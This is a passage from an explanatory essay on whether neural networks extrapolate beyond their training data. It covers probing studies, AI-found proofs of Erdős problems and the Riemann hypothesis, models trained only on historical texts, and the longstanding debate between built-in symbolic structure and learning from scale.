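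Fine-tuning can also make it look as though a network learned something in pretraining when it didn't. Using linear probes on a simulated supernova, Internò and colleagues found almost no usable information about energy in the pretrained networks. A fully fine-tuned network predicted energy fairly well, but this was because fine-tuning had taught it the task.

The probe recovered the physics only approximately. Its average error was about 25%, and the formula that best described its output added a $1/r^2$ term to a leftover expression, whereas Newton's law multiplies $1/r^2$ by the masses. The result also contradicts Vafa and colleagues less than it first seems to. They studied how the network learns a new task, and a network that loses information about force when it trains on force data does not have a strong bias towards Newton's law.

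A linear probe shows that information is present, but the network may not use it to predict orbits. Vafa and colleagues raised this objection to probes in general, since many quantities may be readable from the same activations. An intervention like those on the modular addition network would be more informative. Researchers could change the force represented inside the network while it predicts an orbit, then check whether the predicted path bends by the amount Newton's law requires.

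## New discoveries as evidence of extrapolation

If a large language model proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, researchers can conclude that it did not copy the proof from its training data, even though they cannot yet trace a long mathematical argument through its weights. In 2026, AI systems produced new proofs for several famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics suits this kind of evidence because people or computers can check a proof without already having the answer.

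### What a new proof rules out

A model's proof is evidence of extrapolation only if nobody had already found that proof. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to solve one of the thousands of problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They believed it was the first that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours after they posted the proof, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. In January, a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 of Erdős's problems that a website listed as open. The team reported four new solutions and nine old ones that people had forgotten.

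Unpublished work is harder to rule out as the source of a discovery. Before OpenAI announced its proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, mathematicians were sharing rumours about where the proof came from. OpenAI denied all the allegations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. Outsiders can do little to settle such disputes without access to the training data.

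A proof can also be new without being very different from earlier ones. Applying a standard method to one more case takes little more than interpolation among known proofs. Combining methods that nobody had combined before is a form of systematic generalisation. Inventing a new concept would go further, though the boundary between combining and inventing is vague because mathematicians usually build new concepts out of old ones.

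As with pass@k, many attempts can make up for a low success rate if a checker rejects the failures, but the model still needs good judgement about what to try. Suppose a proof needs five techniques in the right order, out of 1,000 that mathematicians know. There are $1000^5 = 10^{15}$ possible sequences, so a million random attempts would have about a one in a billion chance of finding the right one. A model that succeeds within a reasonable number of attempts must have learned which ideas are promising.

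It is also hard to judge a system's reliability from published proofs, because failures get little publicity. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its best agent had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, or 2.5%.

### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Placing the points one unit apart in a row gives $n-1$ pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about $2n$, because each inner point has four neighbours and each pair involves two points. Each inner point of a large grid also has 12 others at distance 5, since $25 = 5^2 + 0^2 = 3^2 + 4^2$, so making the grid five times smaller turns those distances into 1 and raises the number of pairs to about $6n$.

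Erdős reached $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant, by choosing better distances for larger grids. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards 0 as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do fundamentally better. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed number above 0. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. At that value, $n^{1+\delta}$ doesn't reach twice $n$ until $n$ is about $3 \times 10^{21}$, so nobody could have discovered the effect by drawing small arrangements.

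OpenAI was testing the general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or given it software to search through proof strategies. The model's training could still have included a lot of mathematics, including through reinforcement learning, which can teach models to combine skills.

Erdős's construction can be described with the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form $a + bi$ where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries produce many more differences of length 1. To show that suitable systems exist, it used two tools from algebraic number theory, infinite class field towers and Golod–Shafarevich theory. Specialists knew both tools well but did not expect them to matter for a question about points in a plane.

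Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. In comments that OpenAI published, Noga Alon of Princeton called the use of these tools elegant and clever, and the number theorist Arul Shankar said that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős Problems website, was more reserved, giving "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught mathematicians something new about the problem.

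OpenAI chose which experts saw the result early, so mathematicians' later work on it is better evidence than the first reactions. Within weeks, mathematicians had substantially improved the result, and four of them, including Bloom, had used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of real numbers. The model had evidently found a useful idea that specialists had not thought of.

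The proof also contradicted what most mathematicians believed, so the model's training text probably treated the conjecture as true. As with addition in base 9, the model would have been wrong if it had repeated the familiar answer.

### The cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. The cycle double cover conjecture states that every graph without bridges has a collection of closed loops that together use each edge exactly twice. In a cube, for example, each edge borders two faces, so the outlines of the six faces form the required loops. OpenAI's *A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* notes that a similar method works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn flat without crossings. The remaining cases are harder, and the problem had been open for about 50 years.

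GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the cycle double cover conjecture in just under an hour, using 64 copies of the model running in parallel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*. OpenAI published its instructions to the model in *Prompt Used for “A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture”*, which begins with definitions of the terms and includes a request to resolve the conjecture completely. OpenAI also instructed the model not to give up, according to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*.

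This encouragement contained no mathematics, but it may have helped. Barreto and Price had found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they presented the problem as easier than it was. A model can therefore fail on an open problem partly because its training text associates such problems with failure.

The graph theorist Johannes Carmesin confirmed that the proof is correct and described how it was verified in *The cycle double cover theorem*. Bloom praised the proof but criticised its lack of citations, which makes it harder to tell which steps came from earlier work and so how far the model went beyond it. However, the short running time and published prompt leave little room for continuing human guidance, which is harder to rule out for most other results.

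### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function. For a complex number $s$ with real part above 1,

$$\zeta(s) = 1 + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of $s$. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly 1/2, which places a tight limit on how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread.

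AI systems made partial progress on the Riemann hypothesis before the full proof. Anthropic reported that in August an unreleased version of Claude, drawing on decades of earlier research, raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that AI proved a weaker form of the hypothesis in October and that human experts were able to unpack the proof.

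On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers confirmed that the code compiled and that its final theorem matched a standard statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted. Several independent programs then checked the proof. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) found that it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it adds no unproved assumptions.

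People contributed far more here than in the other two cases. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a contrast between Alpöge's months of expert guidance and the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge chose the general approach, which combined two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and Claude developed much of the technical argument. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*). The proof is therefore strong evidence of what an expert and a model can do together, but weaker evidence of what the model could have done alone.

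It is unclear how new the method is. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into a hard estimate and a more familiar deduction. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers throughout very long intervals. If the zeta function had a zero that violated the hypothesis, those sums would eventually exceed the limit. To prove the estimate, Alpöge and Claude used established tools from several parts of number theory, including chains of "theta lifts", which carry information from one kind of highly symmetric function to another. The chains are extraordinarily long, with about $\sqrt{x}$ links for sums of length $x$.

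Mathematicians have made quick progress in explaining the deduction, but less in explaining the estimate. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that still leaves out the main arithmetic bound. Rubinstein's 265-page guide reduces the estimate to 13 hypotheses without proving any of them outright, and lists the published results that the Lean proof uses.

In March, Terence Tao said that a proof would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Williams (2026) quotes this remark in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* and says it is too early to tell whether the proof contains ideas useful elsewhere, because the proof is long and rough. The long list of established tools suggests a new connection, but it doesn't show whether the way they are combined is a new idea.

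In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that a proof should give people insight and that the AI proofs have not done so. Their objection concerns the value of a proof to mathematicians. A system could extrapolate successfully and still produce something that nobody understands, although this would make it harder to judge how far it extrapolated.

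### The recombination objection

Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers behind the orbit study, called the unit distance result a real conceptual advance, according to 张. He said the model had introduced small new abstractions instead of relying on brute-force search. But it had still combined ideas from the mathematical literature, he said, whereas he saw Einstein's breakthrough as a leap between things that seemed unrelated. Tim Gowers, a Fields medallist, also said that OpenAI's model had used "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", though he did not think any person should get credit for the solution.

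This objection counts against the claim that models create mathematics from nothing, which human mathematicians don't do either, but much less against the claim that models generalise systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge and the SCAN and COGS experiments were about whether networks could combine familiar parts in new ways. A model that finds a useful combination specialists had missed for 80 years has done this at a high level.

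Even if the model has extrapolated, it may not have done so as a person would. Few people who study points in a plane are also experts on class field towers, so most would have had to go far beyond their own experience to connect the two. The model was probably trained on much of the literature in both fields, which may have made the connection less remote. So although experts' surprise is a good measure of how new an idea is to mathematics, it is a poor measure of how far the idea is from the model's training data.

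### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers could measure that distance better if they knew what was in the model's training data. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed training a language model only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. Researchers could check the model's answer against the known theory, which should be absent from the training data.

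The cutoff year affects how hard the test is. Einstein had already published the starting idea of general relativity in 1907, that someone in a closed box cannot distinguish the pull of gravity from the effect of acceleration. Mathematicians had developed the geometry he later used during the nineteenth century. A model with a 1911 cutoff would therefore have to connect and develop existing ideas, a task somewhat like those behind the year's mathematical discoveries. A cutoff before 1907 would be a harder test, because the model would also have to find the starting idea.

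Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on texts from before 1900. According to 张, who cites an account in *Nature*, Hla gave it descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, producing text that sounded like plausible physics without working out how the phenomena were related.

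Even the promising answer is hard to interpret. About two centuries before the cutoff, Isaac Newton had proposed that light consists of particles, so the model may have been adapting an old theory. Hla also used hindsight to choose the prompts. Much of Einstein's achievement lay in recognising which observations and thought experiments mattered, and the prompts supplied some of them.

Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on texts meant to date from before 1930 and tried to use it to predict later scientific results. They ran into leakage, a form of contamination in which later facts enter the training data. Historical documents are often misdated, and digitisation can introduce errors or mix in other material. The model sometimes answered questions about the 1950s correctly. If it had predicted a later discovery, Levine and colleagues would have had to search its training texts for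 the answer before treating this as evidence of extrapolation.

The failures are as hard to interpret as a success would be. Far less digitised text survives from before 1900 than companies use to train modern models, and independent researchers cannot match those companies' computing budgets. A small model might fail to rediscover relativity because it cannot follow a page of physics, whatever the date of its training texts. A useful control would be a model of the same size, trained on the same amount of modern text with the theory removed. If that model failed at ordinary physics problems, the historical model's failure would be weak evidence about scientific creativity. The method is promising, but so far these experiments provide almost no evidence about what the largest models could do.

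### Zahavy's missing jump

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, argues that a larger model of the same kind would still fail. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses the philosopher Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction, induction and abduction. Peirce illustrated it with a bag of beans:

| Reasoning | What is known | What follows or is guessed |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | All the beans in this bag are white, and these beans are from the bag | These beans are white |
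| Induction | These beans are from the bag, and they are white | All the beans in the bag are white |
| Abduction | All the beans in the bag are white, and these beans are white | These beans are from the bag |

Zahavy extends abduction to include inventing a new rule to explain a surprising fact. He accepts that language models are good at induction and rapidly improving at deduction, and that a modern model could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. He asks where the assumptions came from. Einstein could not have deduced them, because they were the premises. Zahavy argues that they could not have come from induction either, because there was too little data. Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost everything astronomers had measured, and the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit.

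He concludes that Einstein made an abductive "jump" from experience to axioms by imagining physical situations, such as falling or accelerating. He argues that language models are "structurally incapable" of this because their symbols have no connection to physical sensation. He proposes adding world models, which simulate how things look and behave, to provide this connection.

The mathematical discoveries of 2026 do not directly refute this argument, because their proofs start from accepted axioms and each finished proof is therefore a deduction. But finding a proof is different from deducing its steps. Nothing in the unit distance problem required a move to class field towers. The model had to guess that they might help and then check that they did, which is much closer to abduction than to following a rule. The results therefore weaken any claim that language models can only recognise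 patterns and carry out deductions, but they leave open whether a model can find new axioms for physics.

Zahavy's argument is weakest where it concludes from the scarcity of data that a separate mechanism is needed. Besides a few measurements, Einstein had Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, Newton's mechanics, Ernst Mach's criticism of it, and a lifetime of physical experience. With so much prior knowledge, a learner can infer a rule from very few new observations, as people do when they continue a curve. Models have done something similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The rules of those games use familiar ideas, so inferring them takes a much smaller jump than relativity did, but it is not obvious that the larger jump needs a different kind of reasoning.

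The experiments on physics give Zahavy more support. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network failed to apply Newton's law to a new task, and Hla's model did not form a theory from observations. But both models were small compared with those that produced the year's proofs, and the orbit network's failure came partly from how it received its data. Such failures cannot show that every language model is structurally incapable of the jump from observations to theory. A single rediscovery by a text-only model whose training data contained no trace of the theory would show that the jump is possible.

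## Whether extrapolation needs built-in structure

Zahavy's call for world models belongs to a dispute that began in the 1980s, over whether neural networks can extrapolate unless their designers build in structure such as variables, symmetries or a program language. People on both sides often run four claims together:

- Networks cannot represent rules over variables.
- Networks can represent such rules, but ordinary training does not find them.
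- Training finds them only if designers build in suitable structure.
- Training finds them without special structure if the data are varied enough.

Researchers need separate evidence to show that a network can represent a rule and that training would find it. For example, they can show the first by setting the network's weights by hand, but this doesn't show the second.

### Rules over variables

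A variable is a placeholder that can take any value of a certain kind. Marcus's example is the English rule that adds "-ing" to a verb stem. The stem is the variable, so the rule works the same way for "walk" and for a new verb such as "outgorbachev". Marcus focuses on rules that give every input its own output, because a system cannot have memorised the output for an input it has never received.

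Copying is the simplest rule of this kind. A computer copies a number by applying the same operation to each bit. A network can do the same if a weight of 1 joins each input unit to the matching output unit and all other weights are 0. Marcus therefore rejects the claim that multilayer networks cannot represent rules. He regards a network with these weights as one way to implement a rule, so its success would not show that the mind works without rules. The network failed the identity task because training did not find these weights for the last digit.

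Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026), in *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, propose building in an operation that attaches a value to a variable. They represent the variable $R$ and its value $F$ as strings of bits and combine them by

$$\text{Bind}(R, F) = R \oplus \text{shift}(F)$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings and gives 1 wherever they differ. In a simplified version, the shift moves the first digit to the end. If $R$ is 1001 and $F$ is 0110, the shifted value is 1100 and the result is 0101. Comparing 0101 with $R$ gives 1100 again, and undoing the shift recovers 0110. The operation works for every possible value, so the system can attach "blicket" to the role of verb stem as easily as "walk".

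But a learner with variables still has to choose a rule. "Copy every digit" and "copy the first three digits, then write 0" are both easy to express with variables, and both fit Marcus's training examples.

### Systematicity and the tensor product

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn based their challenge on the fact that English speakers who can say that John loves the girl can also say that the girl loves John. Someone who had only memorised a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that it is raining. Grammar explains why speakers don't have such gaps, since the two sentences about John consist of the same parts. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts must have parts too.

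Fodor and Pylyshyn were criticising networks in which a single unit can stand for a whole thought. Such a network could have a unit for "John loves the girl" but none for "the girl loves John". It could also infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". They accepted that designers could add the missing units by hand, but they wanted a mechanism that would guarantee systematic abilities, and the only one they knew was a system of structured symbols.

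In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin describes this challenge as a dilemma for network theories. A network theory that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, but one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is not an alternative to that language.

Paul Smolensky replied that a network's state can have parts even when each part is spread across many units. His method, published in 1990 in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, assigns one list of numbers to each element of a structure and another to each position. To place an element in a position, the network multiplies every number in the element's list by every number in the position's list, which produces a table. It then adds the tables for all the elements together to represent the whole structure.

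Let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject position (1, 1) and the object position (1, −1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\3 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

while "dogs chase cats" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}4 & 2\\3 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

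Simply adding the lists for the two words would give (4, 3) for both sentences. To recover the subject of the first sentence, the network multiplies each row by (1, 1), adds the products and halves the total. This gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, the list for "cats". The same procedure would recover any other word in that position.

Smolensky did not want networks merely to copy symbol systems. He hoped they would give ideas such as constituent structure a new mathematical form. However, the tensor product shows only that a network can represent structure. It does not answer Fodor and Pylyshyn's further question of why a network would do so.

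*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) offers part of an answer. The team, which includes Smolensky, looked for tensor products in networks not designed to use them. Some of these networks learned to reverse lists of letters. One half of such a network turned the list into a single vector (a list of numbers), and the other half used the vector to write the reversed list. The researchers fitted a tensor-product formula to these vectors. When they gave the second half the formula's output instead of the real vector, the network's behaviour hardly changed.

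McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in seven language models and could edit it. When they moved "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever. This intervention is better evidence than a close fit because it shows that the model uses the structure.

They also fitted their formula only to sentences in which "scientist" was not the subject, and the formula still worked when "scientist" was the subject. But the language model itself had probably been trained on many sentences with "scientist" as the subject. The test therefore shows that the model represents familiar words systematically, but not what it would do with a word it had seen in only one role. Kim and colleagues' experiment with new tokens came closer to testing that, and their T5 models did poorly.

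### Why every learner needs a bias

Even strong supporters of general-purpose networks accept that learning needs some inductive bias. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces the point to Tom Mitchell, who proved in 1980 that a learner without such a bias can only memorise. In the identity task, the functions that fit the training strings divide equally among the 16 possible answers to 1111, so a learner with no preference among those functions has no reason to answer 1111 rather than 1110 or 0000.

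David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem extends this argument to averages over problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) describes the version for problems with two possible labels, in which every learner is right on 50% of unseen examples when averaged over all such problems.

| True labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 |
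| 1, 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 |

The average is one correct answer out of two, as it would be for any other pair of guesses. The theorem assumes that every possible labelling is equally likely, so the training labels carry no information about the other labels.

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data are much simpler than random data. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. The chance that a random string has a program at least $k$ bits shorter than itself is at most $2^{1-k}$, or about two in a million for $k = 20$. Real datasets, by contrast, are highly compressible. A learner that prefers simple rules can therefore do well on many real problems, even though it would do no better than chance when averaged over all possible problems.

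Neural networks seem to share this preference for simplicity. GPT-3, released in 2020, gave exponentially higher probability to number sequences that short formulas could produce, and its larger versions favoured these sequences more strongly. Even GPT-2 with random weights tended to generate repetitive sequences. Goldblum and colleagues also laid out tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, as images. Convolutional networks, though designed for real images, learned to classify this tabular data well. The no-free-lunch theorem is therefore a poor argument for designing a special learner for each problem.

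Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, recommends "soft" biases, which favour some rules without forbidding others. One of his examples is a polynomial with a larger penalty on higher powers of $x$, so that the model uses them only when the data require them.

A soft bias that works well among the training data can still fail beyond them. Suppose the training points are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). Every cubic of the form

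$$f(x) = x + c\,x(x-1)(x-2)$$

fits them perfectly. Let the penalty be $10w_1^2 + 100w_2^2 + 1000w_3^2$, where $w_j$ is the weight on $x^j$. Its minimum is at $c \approx -0.01$, because reducing the weight on $x$ a little saves more than the small weights on $x^2$ and $x^3$ cost. Between 0 and 2, the curve stays within 0.004 of the straight line. At $x = 10$, however, it gives 2.6, while a model restricted to straight lines gives 10. A fourth point on the line would correct the cubic, but a polynomial with higher powers would have the same problem again.

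The mathematical guarantees for simple rules have a similar limit. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the error $R(h)$ of a rule $h$ on new cases satisfies

$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is its error on $n$ training examples and $K(h)$ is its length in bits. With 50,000 examples and 99% confidence, a 1,000-bit rule can do at most 8.4 percentage points worse on new cases than in training. But the new cases must come from the same distribution as the training examples, so the guarantee does not cover extrapolation beyond the support.

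Simplicity also depends on the language used to measure it. In a programming language with a copy command, "copy the string" is shorter than "copy three digits, then write 0". In Marcus's network, an output that is always 0 needs no connection to the input, so the rule people reject may be the simpler one for the network.

### How designers build structure in

A symmetry is a change that should leave the answer the same or alter it in a predictable way. A cat remains a cat when it moves across a picture. Convolutional networks build in this symmetry by sliding one small set of weights over the whole image. A fully connected layer that joins each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST picture to each of 784 units has 614,656 weights, while a convolution with a three-by-three-pixel window has nine. Suppose every training picture is black on the right. The fully connected layer never trains its weights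 from that side, just as Marcus's network never trained the weights from the last digit, but the convolutional layer can apply the weights it learned on the left to the right side too.

Sharing a single weight among the four digits would solve the identity task in the same way. But the network could then never learn to write 0 in the last place, even if that were the rule. Wilson objects to hard constraints like this because real data may follow a symmetry only approximately. He cites experiments in which a soft preference for a symmetry often worked as well as a hard constraint, and much better when the data had only an approximate symmetry or none.

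Vision transformers have no hard constraint of this kind, yet after training they can respond to shifted images more consistently than convolutional networks. Wilson explains that convolutional networks follow the symmetry imperfectly in practice because the way they sample an image distorts it. Training can therefore teach a model a symmetry that appears in the data, but it is less clear whether it can teach one that never appears there, such as a shift to the side of the picture that was always black.

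Graph networks build in the assumption that the same relation can hold between different pairs of objects. Peter Battaglia and colleagues set out the general case for such designs in 2018. To predict how three planets move, a graph network can use one small network to calculate the effect of each planet on each other planet, six effects in all, and then add up the effects on each planet. With six planets, it applies the same small network 30 times. An ordinary network with inputs for three planets has no input for a fourth. But as the shortest-path experiments showed, the small network must also compute its step correctly for values outside the training range.

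A program-search system looks for a short program that reproduces the examples. Goldblum and colleagues' study of GPT-3 used a small language that can illustrate this. Its expressions contain the number 2, the position $i$ (counting from 0) and the operations of addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, a search that tries short expressions first will find

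$$(2 + i) \times i$$

among the 158 expressions with at most two operations. The next term is then 24, and the formula gives an answer for every later position.

The choice of language is the built-in structure. A search extrapolates well only if the true rule can be written briefly in that language. The computation needed also grows quickly with the number of operations, and there are about 240 million expressions that use exactly seven. The hand-written detectors in Case and Danger's program for the ARC puzzles are built-in structure of the same kind.

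### Learning a bias from practice

A learner can also acquire a bias from earlier tasks. Bayes' rule shows what such a bias has to do. If $D$ stands for the four training strings in the identity task, then

$$\frac{P(\text{copy} \mid D)}{P(\text{last digit 0} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{copy})}{P(\text{last digit 0})} \times \frac{P(D \mid \text{copy})}{P(D \mid \text{last digit 0})}$$

Both rules predict the four outputs perfectly, so the last fraction is 1. The learner's preference therefore depends only on its prior, the probabilities it gave the rules before seeing the data. If copying was the right rule in nine out of ten similar tasks it had seen, it should favour 1111 by nine to one.

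In 2025, Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths developed a way to "distil" a prior into a network. They draw many formal languages, which are artificial languages with exact rules, from a probability distribution and have the network practise on each one. Meta-learning then adjusts the network's starting weights so that it can learn the next language in a few further training steps. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, report that the resulting network can learn formal languages from a few examples. It adjusts its weights for each new language, unlike Lake and Baroni's network, whose weights stayed fixed at test.

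Griffiths and colleagues use categories of objects to show how practice creates the bias. If the correct answer in every practice task depends on shape, the network should learn to expect new categories to depend on shape too. Reversing the test labels in their example would teach it to expect colour instead. The architecture is the same in both cases, so designers can put the structure into the training tasks. Whether this counts as building in structure is partly a matter of definition. McCoy and Griffiths chose the prior deliberately in their method. Nobody chooses a language model's web text in the same way, but it contains plenty of computer code, mathematics and grammatical sentences.

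Griffiths and colleagues conclude that systematic and rapid learning no longer shows that human minds work by manipulating symbols, since neural networks can also learn this way. Symbol systems may still describe the problems that minds solve, even if the underlying process is more like a neural network. They accept that networks show these abilities only after training on data that symbolic systems produced, and note that changes as small as capitalisation can alter a model's behaviour.

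People learn language from far less data than language models do. Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates of 10 million to 100 million words for a human learner, while language models train on trillions, at least 10,000 times as many. Models trained on human amounts of text are less capable. Enough data may therefore replace built-in structure, even if children need such structure to learn as quickly as they do.

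### Scale against structure

The best-known case for scale is *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He argued that building in human knowledge helps at first, but that general methods eventually do better as computing power becomes cheaper. His examples came from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Goldblum and colleagues describe the same trend. Convolutional networks replaced hand-designed image features, and transformers now handle many tasks that once had their own architectures.

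This history is good evidence about which methods eventually perform best, but most of the comparisons used test cases similar to the training data. It also doesn't clearly favour neural networks over program search, because Sutton counted both learning and search as general methods.

Transformers have useful structure too. They apply the same weights at every position, and Griffiths and colleagues compare attention to a computer looking up an address in memory. Trained transformers often contain "induction heads", components that copy a token from earlier in the text largely regardless of which token it is. A transformer is therefore much better equipped for copying than Marcus's network was, although nobody programmed it to copy.

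Nanda and colleagues' network for modular addition is further evidence that training can find exact rules without special structure. The network learned to use circles and angles that nobody had built into it. But it needed weight decay, which is a soft bias, and training examples that covered every number.

Researchers who have recently defended structure differ on how much of it designers should build in. Chuma and colleagues want exact operations on variables from the start. McCoy and colleagues also consider symbolic structure important for intelligence, but take their results as evidence that networks acquire it by themselves. Freeborn suggests that deep networks often learn real regularities in fragments, each reliable in its own area, instead of a few principles that apply everywhere. This would explain why more data can keep raising scores without removing every odd failure.

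Some supporters of general-purpose models also see limits in the present design. Goldblum and colleagues point out that a transformer does a bounded amount of computation for each input, which prevents it from carrying out many simple algorithms. They suggest that future models could vary the amount of computation or use an external memory. Either change would add general structure that does not depend on knowing the task's rule in advance.

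### Tools, written reasoning and programs

Whether extrapolation needs built-in structure also depends on what counts as part of the network, because current systems often use tools outside the network's weights. A Python interpreter, for example, supplies exact variables, loops and arithmetic. When a model writes a program to solve Tower of Hanoi, the interpreter guarantees that the thousandth move follows the same rule as the first. The interpreter's built-in structure carries out the rule, but the model still has to find it, and the interpreter does little to help with that beyond running the model's attempts.

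Designers can also supply a strategy for finding the rule, as Schema's designers did for the ARC-AGI-3 games. GPT-6 Astra succeeded with a general-purpose harness, which is better evidence that a network can develop such a strategy in training.

Written reasoning adds less structure than an interpreter, because the same network carries out every step. But it provides memory, which was central to one of Fodor and Pylyshyn's arguments. They noted that people understand more complicated sentences when they have pencil and paper, and explained this by separating what people know from the memory they have available. A Turing machine, an idealised computer that writes on a tape, can use a longer tape without changing its program. Adding memory to the networks of 1988 meant adding units, which changed the network itself.

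A language model that reasons in writing gains memory without any change to its weights, much like a Turing machine writing on its tape, although the model's memory is limited by the length of its context. Supporters of symbolic approaches can argue that this makes the model more capable because it works more like a classical computer. Supporters of scale can reply that the designers added only a general workspace, which the model learned to use through training. These descriptions are compatible, and the remaining disagreement is about how much designers must specify.

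### Results that would change the argument

Researchers could train a general-purpose network and a structured one on the same data, then test both on cases outside the support of that data. They would then repeat the comparison with larger networks and more varied data, still keeping the test cases out of training. If the general-purpose network kept failing where the structured one succeeded, the case for built-in structure would be much stronger. If the gap closed, that would support the view that varied data can substitute for built-in structure.

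For language, researchers could choose some common words, such as "scientist", remove every sentence in which they appear as subjects, and pretrain a large model from scratch on the rest. The words would still appear often as objects. Researchers could then use McCoy and colleagues' method to test whether the model represents the words correctly when they first appear as subjects, and ask it ordinary questions to test whether it understands the sentences. Success would answer much of Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, because the model would have extended the subject role to words it had never seen as subjects.

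Testing the claim that human-like extrapolation needs built-in symbols requires a different experiment. Researchers would train a general-purpose network on about as much language and visual experience as a child receives, excluding computer code and practice tasks designed to teach composition. If the network learned new words and rules as readily as children do, that would be strong evidence against the claim. A failure would be less decisive, because children also act on the world and talk with other people, and a recorded dataset captures little of that.
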